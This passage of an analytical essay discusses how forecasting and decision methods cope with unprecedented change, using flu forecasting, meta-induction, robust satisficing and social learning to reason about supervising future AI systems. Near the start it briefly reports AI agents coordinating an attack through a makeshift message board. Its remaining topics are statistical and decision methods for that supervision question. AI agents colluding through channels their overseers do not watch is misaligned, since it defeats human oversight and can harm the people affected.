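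The objection is stronger in a world without precedent. Someone who listed the warning signs of trouble with AI systems ten years ago would probably not have included a makeshift message board, yet OpenAI's agents used one to coordinate their attack. Outcomes may be missing from the list too. A rule that sorts loans into "repaid" and "not repaid" cannot classify a third kind. The closest work in machine learning is *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023), about environments that contain different sets of variables. Under certain assumptions, the pattern of a model's errors in the old environment contains information about the influence of an unobserved cause. But someone still has to identify the missing variable when it appears and know that the assumptions hold.

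Experiments on distribution shift also require a sample from the new environment, with outcomes, or there would be nothing to report. People planning for transformative AI have neither the sample nor, perhaps, a distribution to take it from. Brighton argues that for some problems it is more rational to treat the generating distribution as non-existent than to build a theory of rationality on it. If he is right, "shift" is a misleading word for such cases, because it suggests a move from one set of probabilities to another. (Bounds on regret, which limit how far a method falls behind the best one in hindsight, do not need a fixed distribution, but they do need feedback.)

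Predictions can also change what they predict, an effect that Juan Perdomo and colleagues called performative prediction in 2020. In ordinary distribution shift, the environment changes for its own reasons. In performative prediction, the distribution of cases depends on the rule that people use. Suppose an app forecasts how many minutes it will take to cross a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is long. If the app forecasts f minutes, the crossing takes

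90 − 0.5f

minutes. A forecast of 90 then produces a crossing of 45 minutes. If the app forecasts 45 the next day, the crossing takes 67.5. The forecasts swing less each day and settle at 60, which is right because people believe it. But if drivers react three times as strongly, so that the crossing takes 150 − 1.5f minutes, 60 would still be a correct forecast, but the app would not find it by correcting its errors. A forecast of 62 leads to 57, then 64.5, then 53.25, with wider and wider misses.

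Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges when outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. Forecasts about AI may affect outcomes more strongly than this. A convincing warning that automated AI research is dangerous could lead governments to impose controls that make it safer, which would make the warning look mistaken. A forecast of rapid progress could attract the investment that brings it about. In both cases, the forecaster's score would be poor evidence of how well she understood AI. Similarly, Hogarth's physician had a near-perfect record of predicting typhoid because he was spreading it himself.

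People have an advantage over the models in most of these experiments because they can ask why a method worked and replace it. This advantage is less distinctive now that AI agents can reason in words about what they are doing. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* found that step-by-step reasoning during training was important for maintaining performance in unfamiliar domains. But noticing a problem is not enough, since the agents that noticed a broken tool still answered anyway. Xi and colleagues found that in every setting, more than 10% of their agents' failures involved something like confirmation bias, in which the agent was too confident to check further.

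Self-examination also depends on signals that may fail in the new environment. Researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy on new cases without knowing the outcomes, using, for example, its confidence or the agreement between predictions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises these methods for taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions become biased under shift, and adds a second model. The refugees in Germany who felt sure their mushrooms were safe had the same problem. They could have asked a local forager, but nobody has comparable experience of a world with transformative AI.

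### How far the parallel holds

The parallel with distribution shift is nearly exact for a bank, a hospital or a company that runs AI agents today, because new cases keep producing outcomes that show which part of a rule has failed. It is much weaker for someone who has to decide in advance whether to trust a method in a world where AI systems do most AI research. She can still use the distinctions between kinds of shift to work out what would have to stay the same. The experiments also give her good reason to expect that her method will perform worse than it has so far, and some reason to hope that it will still outperform its rivals. But she cannot use them to predict how much worse it will do, because the loss ranged from a few points to most of what a model had learned, depending on details of the new environment that she does not know. For example, a supervisor who correctly judges 84%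 of today's systems should not expect the same accuracy on their successors, and she will have no better estimate until those successors produce outcomes that she can check.

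## Choosing simple rules when conditions change

A supervisor who expects her accuracy to fall, but can't tell by how much, would like a method that loses little accuracy. Gigerenzer and his colleagues recommend simple rules for such situations. They argue that a rule that isn't closely tailored to the old conditions should lose less accuracy when those conditions change. The idea is plausible, and simple rules often do predict well. But many of the tests behind it took place in environments that hardly changed, or gave the simple rule some other advantage.

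### The stable-world principle

In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) states the stable-world principle that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, with or without much data. Chess and Go are well defined and their rules stay the same, so complex algorithms beat people at them. He finds that simple algorithms with a few cues typically do as well as complex ones at predicting human behaviour, such as which offenders will reoffend.

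Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2022) write in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that simple heuristics tend to work well where the future might differ from the past in unpredictable ways. They cite William Sherden, who concluded in 1998 that economists predicted stable quantities such as government spending better than simple heuristics did, but did worse on volatile ones such as interest rates.

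Under the principle, a task can be unsuitable for complex algorithms because it is poorly defined, because it changes, or because there is too little data. More data would solve only the last problem. It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks are unsuitable. Gigerenzer mentioned captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, as something AI still struggled with, but in 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich reported a system that solved all the image puzzles it met in Google's reCAPTCHAv2. Large language models are extremely complex, yet people use them for open-ended, poorly defined requests. A defender could reply that language itself changes slowly, which may be right. But if people decide that a situation was stable only after a complex algorithm has succeeded in it, the principle can't guide anyone's choice.

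### Low variance and robustness to change

An out-of-population test uses cases from a different population than the training cases, such as a later year or another country, whereas an out-of-sample test such as cross-validation uses cases from the same population. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues point out that an unexpected shock can occur only in an out-of-population test. But such a test may not include a shock, and if a second hospital works exactly like the first, a method can pass there without being tested on any change that matters to it.

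Take-the-best succeeded on the 20 data sets because it had low variance in out-of-sample tests. The claim that simple rules withstand change is a separate one, though people often take such results as evidence for it.

In the earlier example, where the right answer was 14, always answering 12 gave an expected squared error of 4, against 9 for a method that was right on average. If the right answer falls to 10 and both methods stay the same, the expected errors are 4 and 25, so the fixed method's advantage grows. If it rises to 18 instead, they are 36 and 25, and the fixed method does worse. Although the fixed method has zero variance in every case, whether it withstands the change depends on which way the right answer moves.

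The submitted manuscript of the *Reply* makes a similar distinction. It states that complex models suffer from variance in out-of-sample prediction and from bias in out-of-population prediction, while a heuristic without adjustable parameters has no variance and "can be" more robust out of population. The caution is warranted because a rule with no parameters can still be badly biased in a new environment.

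*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, is more cautious still. It says that simplifying a model helps when the simplifying assumptions are reliable and hurts when they are wrong. It also says that very complex models can also be robust to noisy data, contrary to what statisticians traditionally thought. So even the low-variance argument for simplicity does not always hold.

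A direct test of robustness compares simple and complex methods on a new population. Gigerenzer describes one in which researchers trained algorithms on one group of patients with bladder, breast or ovarian cancer and predicted survival in another. Tallying, which gives every cue the same weight, worked as well as ridge regression and a related technique called the lasso. This is encouraging for tallying, but it shows only equal performance, and both of the other methods already shrink their weights to avoid fitting noise.

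### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case for simple rules under change concerns influenza. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report each week what proportion of doctor visits are flu-related, but the figures arrive late. Google's engineers tried to estimate the current proportion from Google searches. They examined about 50 million search terms, tested 450 million models and chose a weighted sum of 45 variables. They trained this model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008. In the test, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

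Such a correlation can hide a large error. As Katsikopoulos and colleagues note, forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. More seriously, flu had been common in winter and rare in summer in every training year. When swine flu spread in the spring and summer of 2009, Google Flu Trends underestimated it for months.

The engineers responded by increasing the number of variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version overestimated the proportion of flu-related visits in 100 out of 108 weeks, in some cases by more than 50%. One possible reason is that people searched for flu because they had read about it in the news and not because they were ill. If so, this was concept shift, since the relationship between searches and illness had changed. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014 and shut it down in 2015.

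Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's predictions with a recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's proportion will equal last week's. If oₜ is the official figure for week t and pₜ the prediction,

pₜ = oₜ₋₁

They scored each method by its mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between prediction and official figure:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |pₜ − oₜ|

From March 2007 to August 2015, the full period of Google's predictions, the error was 0.20 percentage points for the recency rule and 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The recency rule was closer in most weeks in each of the country's ten regions. This was an out-of-population test because it ran forward in time through an epidemic that nobody had built into the model.

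### Simplicity or fresh data?

The recency rule is simpler than Google's model, and it also uses last week's official figure, which Google's engineers did not include until their last revision. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested enough other methods, in the paper and the reply, to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Method | Fitted to past data | Uses last week's official figure | Mean absolute error (percentage points) |
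|---|---|---|---|
| Trend damping | One number | Yes | 0.17 |
| Recency rule | Nothing | Yes | 0.20 |
| Regression on last week's figure | Two numbers | Yes | 0.20 |
| Google Flu Trends | Weights for 45 variables, later about 160 | Only from 2014 | 0.38 |
| Figure from a year earlier | Nothing | No | 0.73 |
| Always zero | Nothing | No | 1.80 |

Using the figure from a year earlier is as simple as using last week's, but the error is almost four times as large, and the year-old figure missed the swine flu entirely. Regression is slightly more complex than the recency rule and equally accurate. So the recency rule's accuracy came mostly from fresh data on the outcome, which its simplicity made easy to use.

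Google's search data was still useful. David Lazer and colleagues found in 2014 that combining Google's estimates with delayed CDC figures gave an error of 0.232 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for the delayed figures alone and 0.486 for Google's estimates alone. (These errors cover a different period from those in the table, so the two sets are not comparable.) The combined method was the most accurate of the three and also the most complicated, because it contained Google's whole model.

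The recency rule had another advantage that no forecaster would have had at the time, because the main comparison used the CDC's final figures, which include revisions made after the week is over. With the reports as first published, the average errors were 0.27 for the recency rule, 0.24 for the regression, which has two fitted numbers, and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. The recency rule's average error was still clearly lower than Google's but was now higher than the regression's. Its median relative error remained lower than the regression's.

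### What the commentators said

In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, one of four commentaries the journal printed with the paper, Castle agreed that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but doubted that simplicity makes forecasts accurate. Her main point, stated in her abstract, is that one should not "conflate simplicity with adaptability", meaning a model's ability to capture changes in the process that generates the data. Some complex models adapt well, and a simple rule can be completely rigid, such as using the figure from a year earlier as the forecast.

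Castle also proved that the recency rule can beat the formerly optimal forecast when the average changes suddenly and the forecaster doesn't notice. In a simplified version of her case, each week's figure is halfway between last week's figure and a long-run average, plus noise with variance σ², so the best forecast is the halfway point. If the long-run average jumps from 2 to 5 and the weekly figures jump with it, a forecaster who hasn't noticed will typically predict 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5. Her forecasts will be 1.5 too low on average until she updates the long-run average. The recency rule also misses the jump, but from the following week it is right on average.

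The recency rule is less accurate when conditions are stable, because it carries last week's noise into the next forecast. Its expected squared error is then (4/3)σ², compared with σ² for the best forecast. After an unnoticed jump of size d, the old forecast's error rises to σ² + d²/4. The recency rule is therefore better only if the jump is large relative to the noise (d greater than about 1.15σ), and only until the forecaster updates the old forecast.

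Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, had a different complaint, that the paper they were criticizing reported results for only one time series, which they considered too little for general conclusions. Later flu forecasts partly address this. Gigerenzer reports that Emily Aiken and colleagues found in 2021 that a neural network, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and two kinds of regression could not beat the recency rule one to two weeks ahead. At three to four weeks, however, the neural network predicted best. In forecasts from February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 had disrupted the usual spread of flu, the best method was exponential smoothing, another simple method, which averages past figures and gives recent ones more weight. None of the more complex models consistently beat the recency rule. The recency rule is therefore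 good for the very near future, but its advantage fades within a month.

In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues accepted that the real question is which models suit which situations. They also tested a hybrid that another forecaster, Kesten Green, had proposed, which adds part of the latest trend to the latest figure:

pₜ = oₜ₋₁ + a(oₜ₋₁ − oₜ₋₂)

With a = 0 this is the recency rule, and with a = 1 it assumes that the last change will repeat. They estimated a as 0.44 from data for 2004 to 2007, before the test period. This method, "trend damping", had the lowest error of all the methods in the table, so a value estimated from earlier data remained useful through the swine flu epidemic.

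They still thought that neither averaging several models nor strict statistical selection of variables could handle sudden shocks. They noted that Google's model had failed even after Google cut 50 million search terms down to 45 variables. That is a fair point about Google, but frequent updating is another possible remedy, and the regression that matched the recency rule was updated every week.

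Goodwin, in a commentary with the same main title as Castle's (2022), argued that anyone who chooses a complex forecasting method over a simple one should have to justify the choice. This is good advice, and all four commentaries supported comparing complex methods with simple ones. But requiring people to justify a complex method does not imply that the simple one is safe.

Forecasting competitions also give mixed results. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a 1979 contest on 111 time series in which simple models predicted better than complex ones, and they say that later contests, including M4 with its 100,000 series, had similar results. But the winner of M4 was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, and the leading entries in the next competition, on retail sales, relied on machine learning.

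### Shares, customers and loans

Flu is unusual because the change was large and well recorded. Other well-known successes of simple rules owe more to low variance. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared ways of dividing money among investments. The simplest, called 1/N, puts an equal share into each of N assets. The 14 rivals included models that estimate the best mixture from past returns. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009) report in *Fast and frugal forecasting* that no rival was consistently better. On the Sharpe ratio, which divides the excess return over a safe investment by the volatility of that excess return, a rival beat 1/N by a statistically significant margin in only 6 of 72 comparisons.

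Estimation error explains much of this. With 25 assets, the classic model has to estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. It would need about 250 years of data to beat equal division, and about 500 years with 50 assets. These figures assume that the probabilities of the returns never change, so they reflect the effect of estimating many quantities in a stable market. The comparisons on historical data included real market changes, but they can't show how much those changes contributed to the result.

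Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim (2008) compared a rule that managers use to decide which customers are still active with a four-parameter statistical model. The rule, called the hiatus heuristic, classifies a customer as inactive if she has bought nothing for a certain time, such as nine months. For a clothing retailer with 2,330 customers, the researchers fitted the model to 40 weeks of purchases and tested both methods on the next 40. The rule classified 83% of customers correctly and the model 75%. The scores were 77% and 74% for an airline, and both methods scored 77% for an online music shop.

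Goldstein and Gigerenzer attribute this, too, to estimation error, since the rule had nothing to estimate from the sample. The managers had in effect already estimated the nine-month cutoff from experience in the same industries, and it was within a week of the best value for the clothing retailer. Later comparisons are less one-sided. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite 60 data sets on which the hiatus rule predicted more accurately than random forests and logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. Gigerenzer cites 27 retail businesses where the rule was only as accurate as those two methods.

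The hiatus rule also illustrates how a large change can make a simple rule fail. By early 2021, the pandemic had kept many regular passengers at home for more than nine months. An airline that applied the rule then would have classified many people as inactive when they were only waiting to fly again. Anyone could see the mistake without a more complex model, but the rule includes no way to correct it.

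In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), David Hand, a statistician who worked on credit scoring, argued for simple methods when conditions change. He used ten standard data sets to compare how much different methods improved on always guessing the most common class. Linear discriminant analysis, which dates from the 1930s and uses a weighted sum of the features, achieved at least about 85% of the best known method's improvement. Hand argued that the remaining gain is often smaller than the errors caused by changing populations and badly defined categories, so much of it may disappear in practice.

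Hand illustrated this with a bank's personal loans. A decision tree at first predicted better than the linear method, but its lead faded with later customers. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank would also have been slow to notice this. In this example, change removed a reason to prefer the tree but gave the bank no strong reason to prefer the linear method. The linear method is also not a heuristic in Gigerenzer's sense, because it uses all the features and fits a weight to each.

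Gigerenzer and economists at the Bank of England designed a decision tree for spotting vulnerable banks. Gigerenzer, in a talk also called *Psychological AI*, presents it as three questions:

1. Is the leverage ratio, meaning core capital as a share of total assets, below 4.1%? If so, raise a red flag.
2. If not, is the bank's market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, raise a red flag.
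3. If not, are retail loans more than 1.4 times retail deposits? If so, raise a red flag, and otherwise a green one.

Anyone can follow the tree, but the second question still requires someone to calculate risk-weighted assets, which is complicated. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe the tree's accuracy as competitive with that of logistic regression in out-of-sample prediction of which banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Because the training and test banks went through the same crisis, this result doesn't show how well the tree would work in a crisis with different causes. The cut-off of 1.4, for instance, might be little help in predicting failures in a crisis that starts with falling bond prices.

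### The thirteen keys

Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite a rule for predicting American presidential elections. The historian Allan Lichtman's "keys to the White House" are thirteen true-or-false statements, one of which is that the economy is not in recession during the campaign. If six or more are false, the party in the White House loses. The rule, a form of tallying, came from a study of elections from 1860 to 1980 and has not changed since 1984. Katsikopoulos and colleagues wrote that it had correctly predicted every election since then, including Donald Trump's victory in 2016, when polls and big-data models favoured Hillary Clinton.

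In September 2024, Lichtman used the keys to predict that Kamala Harris would win, but Trump won both the presidency and the popular vote. In 2000 the keys had pointed to Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency, and in 2016 they had pointed to Trump, who won the presidency but lost the popular vote. The rule has been right in nine of eleven elections, whether one judges it by the presidency or by the popular vote, as long as one uses the same measure throughout.

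Nine correct predictions out of eleven is respectable, and one miss in a close election does not refute the rule. But several of those elections were easy to predict, and some keys leave a lot to judgement, such as whether a candidate is charismatic. The person who fills in the thirteen statements can adjust the answers, even though the count itself has nothing to adjust. After the election, Lichtman partly blamed an unprecedented amount of disinformation. In effect, he was saying that the environment had changed, but simple rules are supposed to be most reliable when that happens.

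### What a single transition would lack

Simple rules have their clearest advantage when there are few data compared with the number of things a complex method must estimate. A transition to transformative AI would meet this condition, because there are only two past changes of comparable size to learn from. That is good reason to distrust a model with many parameters fitted to those two cases, but it doesn't show which simple rule to use instead. For example, last week's figure and last year's figure were equally simple predictors of flu, and only the weekly reports showed how much better last week's was.

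The recency rule coped with change because those reports kept coming, each wrong prediction did little harm, and the new level usually lasted long enough for the latest figure to be informative. A single transition might meet none of these conditions. If the important outcome happens only once, there is no later week in which to correct a wrong prediction. In his talk, Gigerenzer mentions the turkey illusion, a version of a story by Bertrand Russell. A farmer feeds a turkey every day, so the turkey expects to be fed again, until the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving. The recency rule would not have helped the turkey, because the latest feeding was like all the earlier ones.

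A transition that unfolds over several years, by contrast, would provide some feedback in its early stages. Rules that respond to the latest results could then help predict things that recur, such as how often an AI system makes a certain kind of mistake each month. They would help less with predictions several steps ahead, given how quickly the recency rule lost its advantage in forecasting flu.

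Even without feedback, simple rules still have the advantage that their assumptions are easy to see. Katsikopoulos and colleagues call a model transparent if its users can understand, memorise, teach and apply it. Their point also applies to supervising AI systems, which they do not discuss. A supervisor who trusts this month's system because last month's passed its tests is using a recency rule. The rule assumes that systems change little from month to month, and she can ask the developers whether that is still true before relying on it.

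## Choosing methods that do not depend on past fit

A supervisor who can't tell whether next year's AI systems will resemble this year's would like a method that works either way. Philosophers, decision theorists and biologists have proposed methods of this kind. She could track how well several methods perform and shift her trust towards the ones that do well. She could choose a plan that turns out acceptably in many futures, or copy people who have already learned how the new environment works. Or she could change the environment so that she can notice mistakes early and undo them. None of these requires evidence that a particular rule fits the new environment, but each needs something else that may be missing there.

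### Weighting methods by their success so far

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposed meta-induction in 2008 as a response to David Hume's problem of induction, the problem of how anyone can justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Ordinary induction projects past events into the future, while meta-induction gives more weight to methods of prediction that have been accurate. Any method can be included, even astrology. A meta-inductivist will follow an astrologer whose predictions come true, and will soon give little weight to one whose predictions don't.

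The mathematics comes from a branch of machine learning that studies prediction with expert advice, to which Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, links his proposal. Suppose there are N methods and T rounds of prediction, and each prediction has a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as wrong as possible). If Lᵢ is the total loss of method i so far, one standard rule gives that method the weight

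wᵢ = e^(−ηLᵢ), where η = √(8 ln N / T)

and predicts the weighted average of the methods' predictions. With ten methods and 100 rounds, η is about 0.43, so a method whose total loss is 5 higher than the leader's has only 12% of the leader's weight. (Schurz's original rule differs slightly. It counts only the methods that have done better than the meta-inductivist herself, in proportion to how much better.)

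Regret is how much worse she has done than the best method in the pool, judged in hindsight. For any measure of loss under which averaging two predictions never costs more than the average of their losses,

average regret ≤ √(ln N / (2T))

With ten methods, the bound is about 0.54 after 4 rounds, 0.11 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000, if she knows the number of rounds in advance and sets η accordingly.

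The proof is short, and it shows why she needs no assumptions about the environment. All the weights start at 1, so their sum starts at N. Whenever she suffers a loss ℓ, the sum shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous size. But the sum can never be smaller than the best method's weight alone. If L is her total loss after T rounds and L\* is the best method's, then

e^(−ηL\*) ≤ N · e^(−ηL + Tη²/8)

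and therefore

L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The value of η given above minimizes the right-hand side, and dividing by T gives the bound. The bound holds however the outcomes arise, even if an opponent chooses them. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because staying close to the best of ten methods helps little if all ten are no better than chance.

A simulation shows how the guarantee could help someone who doesn't know what kind of environment she is in. In Todd and Goodie's *Testing the Ecological Rationality of Base Rate Neglect*, simulated organisms predicted which of two events would follow a cue, 10,000 times in a row. In environments where the events' base rates (how common each event was) changed at least ten times as often as the cue's accuracy, a strategy that used only the cue was right 72% of the time, and one that used only base rates was right 59% of the time.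 When the cue's accuracy was the less stable of the two, the scores were reversed. Someone who picked one strategy blindly could therefore end up with 59%, but someone who pooled both could count on at least 71% in either kind of environment, because the bound for two methods and 10,000 rounds is about 0.006. Todd and Goodie did not test this pool, but they did test a Bayesian strategy that combined both kinds of information and gradually forgot old cases. It was right 74% of the time in both kinds of environment.

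Meta-induction's guarantee is useful only after many rounds of feedback. Guaranteeing an average regret below 0.05 with ten methods takes about 460 rounds, which is less than two years if results arrive every working day and 38 years if they arrive monthly. For 4 rounds, the bound is above 0.5, which makes it worthless for yes-or-no questions because a forecaster who always answers "50%" never trails the best method by more than 0.5. For a single round, the bound is above 1, the largest possible loss, so meta-induction can't help with a decision that people make only once.

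The bound also does not guarantee that she will keep up with change. Suppose one method is right in the first 500 rounds and wrong in the next 500, while another does the reverse. By round 500, the meta-inductivist relies almost entirely on the first method. She keeps favoring it until its total loss nearly matches the second method's, close to round 1,000, so she is wrong for most of the second half. Her regret is still tiny, because each method was also right only half the time.

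One remedy is to treat schedules as methods, such as "use the first method until round 300 and the second afterwards". There are 2,000 schedules with at most one switch, and one of them is right in every round. Because the bound depends only on the logarithm of N, adding them all raises it only slightly, and her average loss would be at most about 0.06. If she allows for up to ten switches, the bound rises to about 0.17, so the guarantee is weaker when the environment changes more often.

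In 2016, Schurz and Paul Thorn examined changing environments and found that no way of choosing among methods is best in all of them, which they called the "revenge of ecological rationality". Following whichever method currently leads can beat Schurz's weighting when one method stays ahead, but it can be wrong nearly every time when the lead keeps changing. They argued that a strategy can improve on the weighting in particular environments only by giving up its general guarantee. They tested such strategies on eight years of predictions from an Australian football tipping competition, where results arrive regularly and the stakes of any single match are low.

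Forecasting transformative AI differs from football tipping in other ways too. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg objects that Schurz's argument needs a notion of optimality that can handle an expanding pool of methods. A forecasting system invented in round 900 has no record for the first 899 rounds, and better AI would presumably add many methods like this. The bound also scales with the largest possible loss. If one mistake can do a thousand times as much harm as a typical one, the guarantee is a thousand times weaker, and it is useless if nobody can recover from the mistake.

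The bound can also mislead when forecasts change outcomes, because it compares methods on what actually happened. If people heed a warning and so prevent an accident, meta-induction shifts weight away from the forecaster who gave the warning. Schurz's *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024) extends his argument from predictions to general laws, but a reasoner would still need results to learn from.

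### Good enough in many futures

A person who can make a decision only once can still ask how wrong she could be and get an acceptable result. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) illustrates this with a student choosing a college. The standard advice is to rate each college on features such as size, location and biology teaching, weight the ratings by importance, and add them up. But the ratings may be wrong, her interests may change, and she can't predict whether she will get along with her roommate. Schwartz and colleagues advise her to ask first what would be good enough, then which college would remain so in the widest range of circumstances.

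Schwartz and colleagues call this robust satisficing. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling for an option that is good enough. Simon recommended it because people have limited time and computing power, whereas Schwartz and colleagues recommend it because the necessary probabilities may not be available to anyone. They think even someone who could calculate perfectly should satisfice when she can't assign meaningful probabilities.

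Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory gives the idea a mathematical form. Let r be the lowest acceptable result. The robustness of an option d is

α(d) = the largest α for which d yields at least r in every case within distance α of the best estimate

and the rule is to choose the option with the largest α(d). Suppose someone wants $1 million for her retirement. She expects a share fund to reach $1.6 million, minus $300,000 for every percentage point by which growth falls short of her estimate. She expects a cautious fund to reach $1.2 million, minus $80,000 per point. The share fund can survive a shortfall of 2 points and still reach $1 million, while the cautious fund can survive 2.5 points, so she should choose the cautious fund, although its expected result is much lower.

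If she raises her target to $1.1 million, the share fund can survive 1.7 points and the cautious fund only 1.25, so the recommendation reverses. The method therefore depends heavily on what she counts as good enough, and it doesn't help her decide that. It also measures robustness outwards from a best estimate. Growth forecasts have a history to draw on, but a best estimate of how transformative AI will affect pensions may be little more than a guess, and robustness near that guess is of little use if the truth is far from it.

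Schwartz and colleagues insist that none of this requires probabilities. In their example, a student is choosing between Brown, which has three relevant biologists, and Swarthmore, which has one. Brown also has good programmes in other subjects she might turn to, so more professors can leave, and her interests can change more, before she regrets choosing it. The argument works because Brown would still satisfy her in every case where Swarthmore would, and in some where Swarthmore would not. But if Brown were the safer choice against losing professors and Swarthmore the safer choice against a change in her interests, she would have to decide which danger matters more. It is hard to see how she could do that without some idea of how likely each one is.

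Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, press this objection in a study of robust satisficing for long-term policy, where they have in mind threats such as climate change, nuclear weapons and AI. They focus on Robust Decision Making, a set of tools that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research institute. In 2000, for example, David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They took these steps:

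1. They built a computer model of an economy in which many different energy users react to policies and to one another.
2. They limited each uncertain quantity to a plausible range. The effect of energy costs on growth, for instance, could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1 on their scale.
3. They chose 1,611 combinations of values to represent the rest, and let the five quantities that mattered most vary across them.
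4. In each scenario, they measured how far each policy fell short of the best one.
5. They searched the full range for counterexamples to their conclusions.

They found that the combination could work better than the tax alone if users had different preferences and either the technology benefited from larger scale or users learned about it by adopting it. These conditions are more useful than a single forecast because a government can see which assumptions its policy depends on.

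But the ranking of plans can depend on how the analyst chooses the scenarios. Suppose that one plan is acceptable in six of ten scenarios and another in five. If the analyst splits a scenario in which only the second plan is acceptable into three variants, the second plan becomes acceptable in seven of twelve scenarios and the first in six. The ranking reverses although nothing in the world has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that counting scenarios amounts to giving them equal probabilities. Proponents could reply by counting sets of probabilities that fit the evidence instead of futures. None of these sets need be correct, so a count of them is not strictly a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad think this reply may work, but not where analysts count futures, because exactly one future will come about.

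Analysts do revise their lists. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), describes how planners of flood defences could use early results to think of new wall designs and to replace scenarios that don't help them choose. This makes them less likely to overlook something important. But in an environment without precedent, a plan that passes all 1,611 tests may still fail in a scenario that nobody has thought of.

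Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to explain why a plan should be good enough in most scenarios rather than the best in most. Suppose 40% of voters want a carbon tax and 60% want a tax with subsidies. If the ballot contains two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split 30–30 and the tax without subsidies will win. This can't happen if people vote for every option they find acceptable. Similarly, a plan should not lose just because a slightly different version of it comes first in some scenarios. Critics of info-gap theory see less of a conflict between satisficing and optimising. *The satisficing vs optimizing debate* objects that anyone who cares about robustness can build it into an optimisation model, as researchers in robust optimisation do. That seems right, but it makes little practical difference to the person choosing a fund, who still has to set the target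 and the range.

Mogensen and Thorstad observe that if robust satisficing is a heuristic in Gigerenzer's sense, it needs evidence of success, but nobody has yet seen the long-run effects of policies chosen this way. They conclude that its appeal must rest mainly on intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable.

Thorstad and Mogensen were more optimistic about heuristics in an earlier paper, *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020). Even small decisions can affect the distant future, for instance by changing who meets whom, and usually nobody can tell whether the effects will be good or bad. As a result, people might be unable to decide anything, or might have to spend enormous effort on every choice. Thorstad and Mogensen address both problems by separating the rationality of a choice from the rationality of the procedure used to make it. A heuristic that ignores the distant future can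 be a reasonable procedure even if nobody knows whether it picks the best option.

A forum post, *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, asks why heuristics that succeed on a local scale should also succeed on a scale of centuries. This is a weak objection to the claim that such heuristics are a sensible use of limited effort, since someone choosing a route to work has little to gain from considering effects centuries away. It is a much stronger objection to the claim that the heuristics produce good long-term results. A government deciding whether to let AI systems run their own research can't simplify the decision by ignoring long-term results, because they are a large part of what is at stake.

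### Copying people who have already learned

A newcomer to a city can learn which neighbourhoods are safe by asking others, without having to be robbed first. Copying others takes little effort and requires no list of scenarios, but it works only if they know something about current conditions. *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning* (McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo, 2012) uses a mathematical model to work out when copying is beneficial.

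In their model, one of many possible behaviours is best, and whoever adopts it multiplies her fitness (roughly, her expected number of offspring) by 1 + b. Individuals can find the best behaviour for themselves, but the effort multiplies their fitness by c, which is less than 1. Alternatively, they can copy someone at random for free. If a share q of the people they might copy have the best behaviour, copying pays when

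1 + qb > (1 + b)c

McElreath and colleagues ran simulations with b = 0.5 and c = 0.8. For those values, copying is beneficial when more than 40% of the others are right.

Now suppose that the environment changes and a new behaviour becomes best. Everything that people learned before is wrong, so at first there is nobody worth copying. If a share p of the population learns independently in every generation and the rest copy at random, the share with the best behaviour t generations after the change is

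q(t) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

With p at 20%, this is 20% after one generation, 36% after two, 49% after three and 59% after four. Learning for oneself is therefore better for the first two generations, and copying is better from the third until the environment changes again.

Following the majority makes the early period worse. If a proportion q of the population are right, someone who copies the majority of three people has a q + q(1 − q)(2q − 1) chance of being right. When 70% of the population are right, her chance is 78%, compared with 70% if she copies one person at random. When only 20% are right, her chance falls to 10%. Majority-following spreads whatever is already common, including errors. McElreath and colleagues found that it could drive out both of the other strategies when conditions differed between places but stayed the same over time, and few people moved between places. It did badly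 when conditions changed everywhere at once.

An individual can also compare two people and copy the more successful one. In the model, this beats random copying whenever success has some connection to the behaviour being copied. But that connection may be out of date, as it was for anyone on Leaning-Bear's reservation who still copied the respected warriors.

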